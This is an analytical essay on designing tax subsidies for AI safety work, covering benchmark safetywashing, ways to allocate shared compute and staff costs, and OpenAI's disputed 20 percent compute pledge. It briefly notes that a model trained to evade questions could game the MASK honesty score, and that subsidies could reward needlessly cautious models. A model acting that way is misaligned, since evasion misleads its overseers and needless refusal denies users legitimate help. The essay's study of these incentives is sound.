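The tax authority would then have had to decide when the research ended, as it does when a pilot plant becomes a normal production unit. That date would be hard to find for RLHF, because researchers most want to study the failures of the models that customers use.

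### Other techniques with paying customers

Several other safety techniques would attract private money too. The buyers in the table are hypothetical.

| Technique | Possible safety benefit | Who would pay without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Developers could notice that a model is deceiving its users. | A bank that has to explain why its model turned down a loan |
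| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) | Criminals find it harder to get instructions for a weapon. | A retailer whose customers try to trick its chatbot into offering discounts |
| Monitoring of agents | Someone can stop an agent that exceeds its permissions. | A software company that lets agents change its code |
| Cyber defense | Developers can find and repair security holes before attackers use them. | A hospital that can't afford to have its records stolen |

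Arbel (2026), a law professor who argues for rewarding AI safety, notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that markets may not fully pay for properties such as interpretability and resistance to malicious inputs. This seems right. A bank wants to know why its model refused a loan, but has little reason to find out whether the model would deceive its developer. A retailer will pay to stop malicious inputs from making its model offer false discounts, but if a stranger uses the same model to build a weapon, other people bear most of the harm. A subsidy could therefore pay for safety work that customers won't. But a timesheet entry for "interpretability" doesn't show whether the engineer was working on explaining loan decisions or detecting deception.

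Cyber defense has a further problem because a tool that finds security holes is just as useful to an attacker. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point about chemistry, where the capability that lets a model tutor students also makes it more dangerous.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability

A government could try to avoid judging the work by paying for results, such as higher scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such scores measure anything besides general capability.

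They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and other subjects. They arranged the results in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the set of weights, *PC*₁, along which the models differed most. The capability score of model *i* is its weighted total:

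Capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the results. The listed scores include −7.56 for a very small Qwen model and 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on each safety benchmark with how they ranked on capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. They also compared the safety rankings with the amount of computation used to train each model, where they could estimate it.

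| What a high score indicates | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, or a model standing in for them, prefer the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Recognizes everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Echoes the user's opinions less | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
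| Shows less social bias | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Answers hard questions (used in research on supervising stronger models) | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Copes with misleading or altered text | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
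| | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Resists jailbreaks | Human-written | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| | TAP (another model writes them) | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| | GCG (an algorithm computes them) | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Knows less that is useful for weapons or attacks | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. These include tests of human preference, which RLHF trains models to satisfy. A developer could raise its score on these tests just by training a larger model, since people tend to prefer answers from more capable models.

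A safety measure's correlation with accuracy could depend as much on the formula as on the property being measured. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. Another, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. Similarly, in image models, resistance to naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to computed distortions had a correlation of −41.8 percent.

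A negative correlation means developers cannot raise the score by making a model more capable, so Ren and colleagues consider the WMDP tests safe from safetywashing. But a government that paid for high WMDP scores would reward models that know little about anything, and the smallest, weakest model would probably score highest.

These correlations describe differences between models, so they do not show that a technique is worthless if it raises a capability-linked score. A developer could apply the technique to one model and measure the change. Ren and colleagues considered this test as a safeguard but thought developers would ignore it. BBQ, for example, includes a version with unambiguous questions only for comparison. Scores on that version have a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, and Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result. Ren and colleagues also observe that researchers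 describe capability work as safety work to win grants. A tax credit would give companies the same reason to relabel their work.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work supports its main finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The overall findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

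Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception, because they measured something distinct. But models that scored well on them tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which measure how often a model turns down harmless requests. A developer subsidized for refusals could therefore collect more money by making its model needlessly cautious.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the 2024 study, aims to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It first pressures a model to make a false claim, for example in a press statement, and then asks neutral questions about the same fact to find out what the model treats as true. A claim that conflicts with those answers counts as a lie. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3 percent for accuracy and −59.9 percent for honesty. A careful design can therefore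 keep a safety score from rising with capability. But the honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, and evasive answers do not count as lies, so a developer could raise the score by training a model to evade questions.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The model's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records it correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16 with those scores.

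Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off among the first seven models between marking safe records as safe on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was near zero (0.02) across 18 models, so the first result may have been chance.

Safety work can still be distinct from capability work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements would be expected to. But it is hard to write a subsidy rule that covers this kind of work and little else.

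### Four rules and the cases that defeat them

The simplest rule would be to subsidize any work whose stated purpose is safety, but that would have included RLHF, which also improved OpenAI's products. Christiano had publicly explained his safety reasons for working on RLHF two years before he joined the company, so he would have passed even a thorough check of his motives. A firm with worse motives could qualify by describing its work the same way.

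A government could instead exclude work the firm would have done anyway. Suppose a bank refuses to buy an AI agent unless the developer supplies a monitor that blocks unauthorized payments. The developer would build the monitor without a subsidy, so the rule classifies it as product work, even though it prevents real harm. A careless rival that would not have built one could collect the subsidy for the same monitor. The rule therefore doesn't separate safety work from product work, though it may still be a sensible way to save public money. It is also hard to apply. Christiano and Oliver both knew the history of RLHF well but disagreed about whether somebody else would have developed it.

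Ren and colleagues would judge work by whether it improves safety more than capability. This is the most promising of the four rules, but it depends on how a government measures safety. In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

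A monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. If a developer replaced one of those five with a monitor that flags everything, the developer's safety score would rise and the capability of its main product would not change. The replacement would count as pure safety work under this rule, even though nobody could use the new monitor.

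Finally, a government could pay only for work that the firm publishes. Other developers would then benefit, which is the usual reason to subsidize research. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have qualified because Google researchers published it. Christiano describes them as ordinary language researchers with no connection to safety work, and their paper probably did more for AI capabilities than any other of its time. The rule would also exclude some real safety work, such as tests that contain dangerous details about weapons.

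Combining the purpose and publication requirements would help, but not with the main case, RLHF. OpenAI published its first RLHF results, so that work would have met both requirements.

### Correct claims that buy nothing new

When a firm claims a subsidy for safety work it would have done anyway, the government wastes money, but the firm has not relabeled anything. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on human feedback, with $40 million going to how the model handles dangerous requests and $60 million to style and clarity. A government then introduces a 20 percent credit that covers only the work on dangerous requests, and the developer changes nothing about its training.

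If the company claims the $40 million as safety work, it receives $8 million. The claim is correct, but the government gets no extra safety. If the company also relabels the $60 million as safety work, it receives another $12 million. An audit could recover the $12 million but not the $8 million. In practice, many comparisons would belong in both groups, such as a choice between a sound answer and a muddled one to a question about drug doses.

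The developer in this example collects up to $20 million for training it already does, and its only extra cost is the paperwork. Arbel argues that it would be economically irrational for companies to devise elaborate schemes to redirect modest safety subsidies toward capability research, but this developer doesn't need a scheme because it isn't redirecting anything.

An incremental credit, which pays only for spending above a base, would avoid paying the $8 million. With a base of $40 million, the developer that changed nothing would get no credit for its correct claim. It would still get $12 million for the relabeled work, unless it also had to include work on style and clarity in its base, as the American research credit requires for new categories of spending. But a base works poorly when spending is growing fast. OpenAI's research expenses more than doubled in 2025. If the developer's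 spending on dangerous requests was going to double to $80 million anyway, the incremental credit would pay $8 million for the increase and buy no additional safety.

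## Dividing shared computing, staff and infrastructure between safety and capabilities

After deciding which work counts as safety, a government would still need to determine how much that work cost. Safety teams often study the same model the company sells, and training that model can cost far more than all of the team's experiments. The size of a safety subsidy could therefore depend mostly on how much of the shared training cost a developer may count toward the subsidy.

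### Direct, common and joint costs

A direct cost is one that accountants can identify with a single project or product. If a developer hires a laboratory to test whether its model would help someone make a weapon, the fee is a direct cost of safety. Young (1985), *Cost Allocation*, collects several approaches to dividing costs that are not direct. In the same book, Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg distinguish common costs from joint costs. A common cost pays for one service with several users, such as a computer center that serves two divisions of a firm. A joint cost arises when one process yields several products, as when a packing house buys a steer and gets both beef and hide.

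An AI developer has both common and joint costs. Its computing cluster is a common cost, and a log can record how long each team used the machines. The main training run is a joint cost because it produces a model that the developer can both sell and study, and no meter can measure how much of the electricity went to each purpose.

No division of a joint cost is uniquely correct. A packing house can't buy a steer's hide without its beef, so no observation could settle whether the hide accounts for 5 or 15 percent of the steer's price. According to Grinyer and Kouhy's *Matching and incorrigibility*, the accounting theorist Thomas argued in 1974 that all allocations made to match costs with revenue are "incorrigible", meaning no evidence could prove them wrong.

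This often does little harm. The packing house can decide whether to buy the steer by comparing the steer's price with what the beef and hide will sell for together. A developer can decide on a training run in the same way and may never have had a reason to divide the cost, but a credit for safety spending would give it one.

### One budget, four claims

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion in a year: $800 million on the main training run, $150 million on later training with human feedback, $20 million on the safety team's experiments, $10 million on safety evaluations and $20 million on monitoring its AI agents. The government pays a 25 percent credit on safety spending.

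| What the developer counts as safety | Claim | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and evaluations | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| The same, plus monitoring | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| The same, plus half of the later training | $125 million | $31.25 million |
| The same, plus a proportional share of the main run | $625 million | $156.25 million |

For the last claim, the developer excludes the main run and finds that 62.5 percent of the remaining spending, $125 million of $200 million, went to safety. It then applies the same percentage to the main run, which adds $500 million. The largest credit is almost 21 times the smallest and more than three times what the company spent on experiments, evaluations and monitoring, although the developer has not misdescribed any job.

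The proportional method also multiplies the effect of relabeling. If the developer relabels another $1 million of later training as safety, the claim rises by $5 million, because the method also assigns $4 million of the main run to safety. The credit rises by $1.25 million, more than the amount relabeled. If the developer instead spends an extra $1 million on real safety experiments, the credit rises by only about $620,000, roughly half as much, because the total of the other costs grows too.

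### Rules for sharing a training run

Engineers met this problem in the 1930s, when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency, built dams for navigation, flood control and electric power. In the data that Young reproduces, building for all three purposes cost $412.6 million, and building for only flood control and power would have cost $367.4 million. The difference, $45.2 million, is the incremental cost of navigation. A separate project for navigation would have cost $163.5 million, which is navigation's stand-alone cost.

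Young explains why a fair charge for navigation should lie between its incremental cost and its stand-alone cost. If the charge is lower, the other purposes subsidize navigation, and if it is higher, navigation would be cheaper to provide alone. The same tests apply to groups of purposes, but they leave a range of $118 million for navigation. The TVA said it had used judgment rather than any one formula, an approach the economist J. S. Ransmeier compared to a "trance method".

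The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives a single figure. Imagine that the purposes join the project one at a time in random order, and each pays whatever it adds to the cost when it joins. The Shapley value is a purpose's average payment over all possible orders. With two purposes there are only two orders, so for safety it is

½ × (stand-alone cost of safety) + ½ × (incremental cost of safety)

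*Industrial Symbiotic Relations as Cooperative Games* (2018) derives the same midpoint for two firms that share operating costs.

To apply these rules to the developer, suppose that $50 million of the later training served only safety, $50 million served only the product, and $50 million served both. Without the safety work, the developer would have spent $900 million, so safety's incremental cost is $100 million. Doing the same safety work without a product would have cost $950 million, assuming it needed an equally capable model.

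| Rule | Cost assigned to safety | Credit | What an auditor would have to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | $100 million | $25 million | What the developer would have spent without the safety work |
| Shapley value | $525 million | $131.25 million | That amount, and the cost of the safety work without a product |
| Proportional use | $625 million | $156.25 million | How much of the other spending was for safety |
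| Stand-alone cost | $950 million | $237.5 million | The cost of the safety work without a product |

All four figures pass Young's tests. A developer would choose stand-alone cost if it could, but a tax authority could object that the stand-alone costs of safety and capabilities add up to $1,850 million, far more than the developer spent. The developer's next choice would be proportional use.

Young favors the Shapley value for dividing costs repeatedly inside a firm because it never rewards a division for becoming less efficient. It looks like a fair compromise here too, but it depends heavily on a guess about what the safety work would have cost on its own. If the safety team could have used a free public model, safety's stand-alone cost would drop from $950 million to $150 million, and its Shapley value from $525 million to $125 million. The developer would probably argue that weaker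 public models don't show the same dangers, and it might be right, so an auditor would have to settle a scientific dispute to check the tax claim.

Incremental cost is the easiest of the four to check, since half of the $100 million consists of experiments, evaluations and monitoring that leave their own records. It also suits the purpose of a subsidy best. The developer would have paid for the main run anyway, so a credit on the run buys no extra safety. The rule can still cover part of the run. If the developer pays $5 million to filter instructions for weapons out of the training data, that $5 million counts. (The American court that let a poultry company count the full cost of raising its birds took the opposite approach.)

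Other allocation problems give no reason to expect a formula that everyone will accept. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) compares methods for sharing the cost of water projects. In the Swedish example in Young's book, the same group of towns would pay from 3.9 to 6.6 million crowns, depending on which of four such methods is used. Young concludes that the best choice depends on the context and the available information.

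Theodore Groves, another contributor to the book, considers a firm whose divisions share computing facilities and whose managers don't know what the facilities are worth to each division. He proves that no rule can at once charge the divisions exactly the full cost, lead the firm to buy the right amount of computing, and always make honest reporting each division's best choice. His proof concerns reports inside a firm rather than tax claims. A safety credit would add another problem, because the whole company would gain if the safety team overstated its use of the shared computing.

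### Records of staff time

The simplest way to divide salaries is by team. Suppose a developer's safety team has 40 people who each cost $500,000 a year and spend 30 percent of their time on ordinary product problems. Counting the whole team gives $20 million, but only $14 million of that is for safety work. Another 200 engineers on other teams spend 5 percent of their time on safety, which is worth $5 million at the same pay. The correct total is therefore $19 million, and counting by team comes close only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel. But once a credit depends on the label, the developer can rename a 40-person product team as a safety team and add another $20 million to its claim.

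Time sheets can divide the hours of staff who do both safety and capabilities work, but an engineer who fills hers in on Friday may not remember what she did on Monday, and she may know which code earns the credit. Some hours also have no correct split. An hour spent writing instructions for the people who compare a chatbot's answers may improve both its refusals and its style. The engineer could record that hour as half safety and half capabilities, or entirely as either, and an auditor would have no firm basis for correcting her.

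An auditor could instead ask employees at random moments what they are doing. With 1,000 answers, the estimated share of time on safety would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, and employees wouldn't have to recall a whole week's work. Employees should describe the task, and the auditor should classify it.

### Records of machine time

On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. It typically logs which account started a job, how many chips the job used, and when it began and ended. These logs are good evidence of how much computing a job took, but they don't show its purpose. To identify that, a company may rely on a tag such as "safety-evals" that an engineer picks when submitting the job.

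Developers can easily change the tags on computing jobs. They could make "safety" the default for a team that does mixed work, or retag a year of old jobs after the government announces a credit. They could also add a one-hour safety test to a 100-hour training job and tag the whole job as safety. An auditor with monthly copies of the logs would notice the retagging and could ask about the new default. But the auditor would have to read the job's code to find the added test, and could not tell from any log how much of the main run was for safety.

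A developer also has to price each chip-hour. If the safety team used 10 million chip-hours at $2 each, its experiments cost $20 million. If the developer adds a share of the cost of idle machines, buildings and network staff, the price might rise to $3 and the total to $30 million, even though the recorded hours are the same.

### Stanford's overhead

American universities and the federal government have argued for decades over how much of a university's overhead belongs to research. When the government pays for research at a university, it covers direct costs, such as a scientist's salary, and adds a percentage for overhead, such as electricity, libraries and administration. The percentage is roughly the overhead that the university allocates to research divided by its direct research costs. If the university allocates more of its overhead to research and less to teaching, the percentage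 goes up on every grant.

In *Federally Sponsored Research*, Socolar (1991) of the GAO told a congressional subcommittee that Stanford University's overhead rate had risen from 58 percent in 1980 to 74 percent in 1990. At the 1990 rate, a project with $100,000 of direct costs brought Stanford another $74,000 for overhead. The GAO had found $3.6 million of improper charges in Stanford's overhead, and the government had paid almost $1 million of that. The most famous charge was for depreciation on a 72-foot yacht. Stanford bought the yacht for $100,000, recorded it at its appraised value of $1.2 million, and reported $120,000 of depreciation in the first year, more than the purchase price. The government paid about $30,000 of that depreciation.

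The yacht was a small accounting error. Socolar thought the formulas for dividing overhead could lead to far larger overcharges. Federal rules set a default method for each kind of cost but let a university use another if a special study justified it. Stanford had about 90 agreements on its methods with the Office of Naval Research, the Navy agency that negotiated its rate. Socolar criticized several of the results:

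- **Library.** Stanford's method assigned $12.5 million of library costs to research in 1988, compared with $5.2 million under the default. It charged nothing for buying books to visitors from outside the university, on the reasoning that it had bought them for its own people.
- **Utilities.** A consultant studied 10 buildings used mainly for research and applied the results to all 660 on campus.
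- **Roads.** Stanford charged dormitories and other non-academic buildings only for the roads directly serving them. It divided the cost of the rest among academic uses, including research.

The difference in library costs for that one year was about twice the total improper charges the GAO had found. The books and their prices were real, so an auditor checking receipts would have found nothing wrong.

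Paul Biddle, the Navy's representative at Stanford (not the accounting researcher), alleged $200 million in overcharges and later raised his estimate to $480 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford Investigated on New Overbilling Charges*. The Navy office's inspector general considered the first figure speculative but saw some validity in the concern. In April 1991 the Navy canceled the agreements, retroactive to the previous September, and imposed a rate of 55.5 percent for the year. Stanford appealed, and its chief financial officer said at least $20 million was at stake, according to the Stanford University News Service's *Stanford appeals imposed cut in indirect-cost reimbursement*.

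The two sides settled in October 1994. Stanford paid $1.2 million for 1981 to 1992 and dropped its appeals, according to the Stanford University News Service (1994). The Navy acknowledged that the agreements had been valid and that it had no claim for fraud. The government gained more than this payment, because Stanford had already repaid improper charges in 1991 and now gave up its claim to the $20 million. Stanford had also spent more than $25 million on outside accountants and consultants, over 20 times the final payment.

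The settlement upheld the agreements, but it did not establish that research accounted for $12.5 million of library costs. A developer that persuaded a tax authority to accept a generous formula for its training runs might also keep the money even if auditors later objected to it. Slow audits would make this worse. Stanford University's *Financial Infrastructure*, an account by its president at the time of the settlement, complains that the government's audits were ten years behind.

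### Caps and flat rates

Other universities had similar problems. GAO's *Federally Sponsored Research* (1992) reported deficient allocation methods at Harvard Medical School, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California at Berkeley. From October 1991, the government capped its payments for any university's administrative costs at 26 percent of direct costs. GAO's *University Research* (1995) found that the cap lowered the administrative rates of 69 of the 140 universities it surveyed and saved about $104 million a year. But the cap did not cover buildings and libraries, whose costs kept growing, and the average overall rate rose from 48.8 percent in 1986 to 50.5 percent in 1995.

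In 1993 the government also told universities to treat the salaries of administrative and clerical staff as overhead in most cases. Otherwise a university might charge a secretary's salary directly to a grant and collect part of it again through its overhead rate.

The GAO also listed other options, including ending special studies for library and utility costs and setting a flat overhead rate for each university. Almost all the universities and officials it consulted opposed an overall cap because they thought it would leave too little money for modern laboratories. But measuring overhead more precisely is expensive. Stanford expected its first round of new allocation studies to cost $3 million to $5 million, plus $2 million a year for updates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford Assailed Over Bid to Bill U.S. for Study*. A federal audit official refused to let the government pay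 for the studies.

The dispute over overhead rates continues. AIP reports that several federal agencies tried to cap all overhead at 15 percent in 2025 and that courts blocked them. Some universities have rates of 60 percent or more.

A safety credit could from the start cover direct safety costs plus a flat rate, perhaps 20 percent, for shared infrastructure, and exclude the main training run. The developer in the example could then claim its $50 million of experiments, evaluations and monitoring plus $10 million, for a credit of $15 million. The developer couldn't raise its credit by choosing a different formula, though a safety team that needed unusually expensive shared equipment would get too little. The developer would still gain by reporting overhead as a direct cost. If it assigned $10 million of network engineers' pay to the safety team, its claim would rise by $12 million, so the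 government would need a rule like the one for secretaries.

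## OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge and the checking of safety budgets

Any rule for dividing compute between safety and capabilities requires someone to know how much compute there is and who uses it, but outsiders usually have to rely on what the developer tells them. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of its compute to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Former employees say the team set up for this work got far less, while OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. The promise was vague enough that both could be right. No tax benefit depended on it, and without a breakdown of OpenAI's compute, nobody can show that the company relabeled anything.

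### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of July 5, 2023, by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. They were to lead a new team that would try, within four years, to solve "superintelligence alignment," meaning how to get AI far more capable than humans to do what people intend. They wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

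Sutskever and Leike called the new team OpenAI's main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. They said its work would add to what OpenAI was already doing to make products such as ChatGPT safer. They thought training with human feedback would stop working once people could no longer judge what an AI system was doing. So ordinary training of ChatGPT with human feedback presumably didn't count toward the 20 percent.

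Their plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with vast amounts of compute. That gave OpenAI a reason to use more of the 20 percent near the end of the four years. The plan also made the purpose of the compute less clear, since a system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too.

### What the team got

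Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," CNN (2024) reported. OpenAI confirmed to CNN that it had begun to dissolve the team and move its members into other research groups. A spokesperson said this would help the company reach the same goals.

A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's compute budget never came close to 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. According to these sources, OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask between reviews for "flex" compute, or extra chips for new projects. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled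 a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held up its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

These people were anonymous, and some may have resented how the company had treated their team. Every research group also wants more chips, so refusals alone are weak evidence. But other accounts agree with theirs. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years and spoke under his own name, though he gave no figures. OODA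 Loop relayed a team member's account that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. That person may have been one of Kahn's sources, so the reports may not all be independent. Still, it is hard to believe that the team received close to a fifth of the 2023 compute.

A more precise figure appeared in April 2026, when the New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The magazine drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei's notes can't be the source of the percentage, because he left OpenAI before it made the promise. Tech Brew doesn't explain where the figure comes from, or whether it is a share of the 2023 compute or of everything OpenAI had at the time. The hardware's age also matters, because if an old chip does a third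 as much work as a new one, a team with 2 percent of the chips has only about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

Another way to estimate safety's share is to count people. A former employee told Fortune (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work, had fallen from about 30 to 16. This is one person's count, and it depends on whom he included. A few months earlier, OpenAI had moved about 25 people from the superalignment team into other groups, where they may or may not have continued doing safety research. A headcount also can't be converted into compute, because one researcher's experiments may use a thousand times as many chips as another's.

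Announcements about staffing have the same weakness. Suppose a developer moves 100 engineers from product features to security and reliability and calls this an investment in safety. Security can be safety work. Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. But good security also protects a company's trade secrets, and customers would pay for better reliability anyway. To judge the announcement, an outsider would need to know what the 100 engineers did before and after the move.

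Some former OpenAI employees testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on its AGI readiness team, said OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization," according to NeuronFeed. She also said Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. Her testimony supports the claim that safety had lost priority, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its 20 percent computing pledge. The trial was about whether OpenAI had violated its charitable mission, and the judge warned lawyers at the start that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Given the trial's scope, the verdict is also poor evidence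 of whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Two months later, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman in a letter whether the company planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety." Their summary of the pledge left out the words "secured to date" and the four-year period. They asked what steps OpenAI was taking, but they asked for the actual percentage only if it did not plan to honor the commitment, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

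Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman then posted that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company," as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024).

OpenAI has a point that compute for other teams could count toward the pledge, since the 2023 post said that many teams would contribute. The post offers much less support for counting every kind of safety work, because Sutskever and Leike promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described the safety of current products as separate.

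The difference could be large. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute and already used 12 of them to make its products safer. If the pledge covers only superintelligence alignment, OpenAI has to find 20 units for that work, but if it covers all safety efforts, OpenAI needs only eight more and could get some of those by counting more of its human feedback training as safety.

A company can define safety broadly in good faith. When Leike resigned, the problems he thought deserved more attention included security, monitoring and societal impact as well as alignment. But the broader the definition, the less anyone can learn from a percentage about research on superintelligence. In May 2024 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models under development and called for "harmony of safety and capabilities." Combining the two may be a sensible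 way to do research, but it makes them even harder to separate in a budget. By 2026 Altman was telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects," according to Tech Brew.

### How much compute 20 percent was

The 2023 post gives no total for the compute OpenAI had secured. "Secured" might mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it might include capacity reserved for later years, which could have been much larger.

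The timing was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table shows these possibilities for a company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its compute every year. It also includes a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would use in those years, which is what a casual reader might have expected.

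| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the starting capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 20% of one year's starting capacity, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |
| *Company's total compute* | *100* | *200* | *400* | *800* | |

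The most generous meaning requires 300 units and the least generous requires 20. Even if the company sets aside a fifth of its original capacity every year, safety's share of its total compute falls from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. If total compute tripled every year instead of doubling, that share would be below 1 percent by the fourth year.

OpenAI's spending has grown at about this pace. A fixed sum equal to 20 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute bill would be about 8 percent of what the company paid Microsoft in 2025 and less than 3 percent of its compute commitment for 2026. These shares are measured in dollars. The share of actual computing power would shrink faster, because chips have come to provide more computing power per dollar.

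Suppose the New Yorker's figure means that the team got 1 or 2 of the 100 units in its first year. That is a tenth or less of what the team should have received if the promise meant 20 units a year, and less than half if it meant five. But it is exactly on schedule if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the last year. Such a plan would even have suited the idea of building an automated researcher first. The four years run until July 2027, so until then OpenAI can say that the rest is still to come. (A team that no longer exists can't use it, but OpenAI says the promise was for the whole company.)

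OpenAI could have made a promise much easier to check. For example, it could have promised to devote at least 5 percent of the computing power it used each quarter to superintelligence alignment, published the total, and listed the kinds of projects that counted. A missed target would then have shown up within three months.

### What an outside checker would need

An auditor would still need to check a published percentage, starting with the total, because a developer can raise safety's share by leaving out other compute. Suppose a developer reports 200 million chip-hours of safety work out of a total of one billion, or 20 percent. If it omitted 600 million chip-hours used to serve customers, the true share is 12.5 percent. The auditor would find the omission in cloud suppliers' invoices, since suppliers bill for every machine they rent out. The auditor would also have to adjust for the age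 of the chips, or a developer could give its safety team old chips and count them as equal to new ones.

The checker would then need the log of every computing job to confirm that the jobs add up to the total. Because engineers choose the labels, the checker should also read the code and project plans behind a random sample of the jobs labeled as safety. If two-fifths of the sampled computing were ordinary product training, the checker would cut a claimed 20 percent to 12 percent.

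People will disagree about whether some of those jobs were safety work. The checker could reduce the problem by classifying each job twice, first as research on controlling superintelligence or not, then as safety work of any kind or not. If the results were 2 and 15 percent, for example, the developer and its critics would have the same two figures to work from, even if they disagreed about which one mattered.

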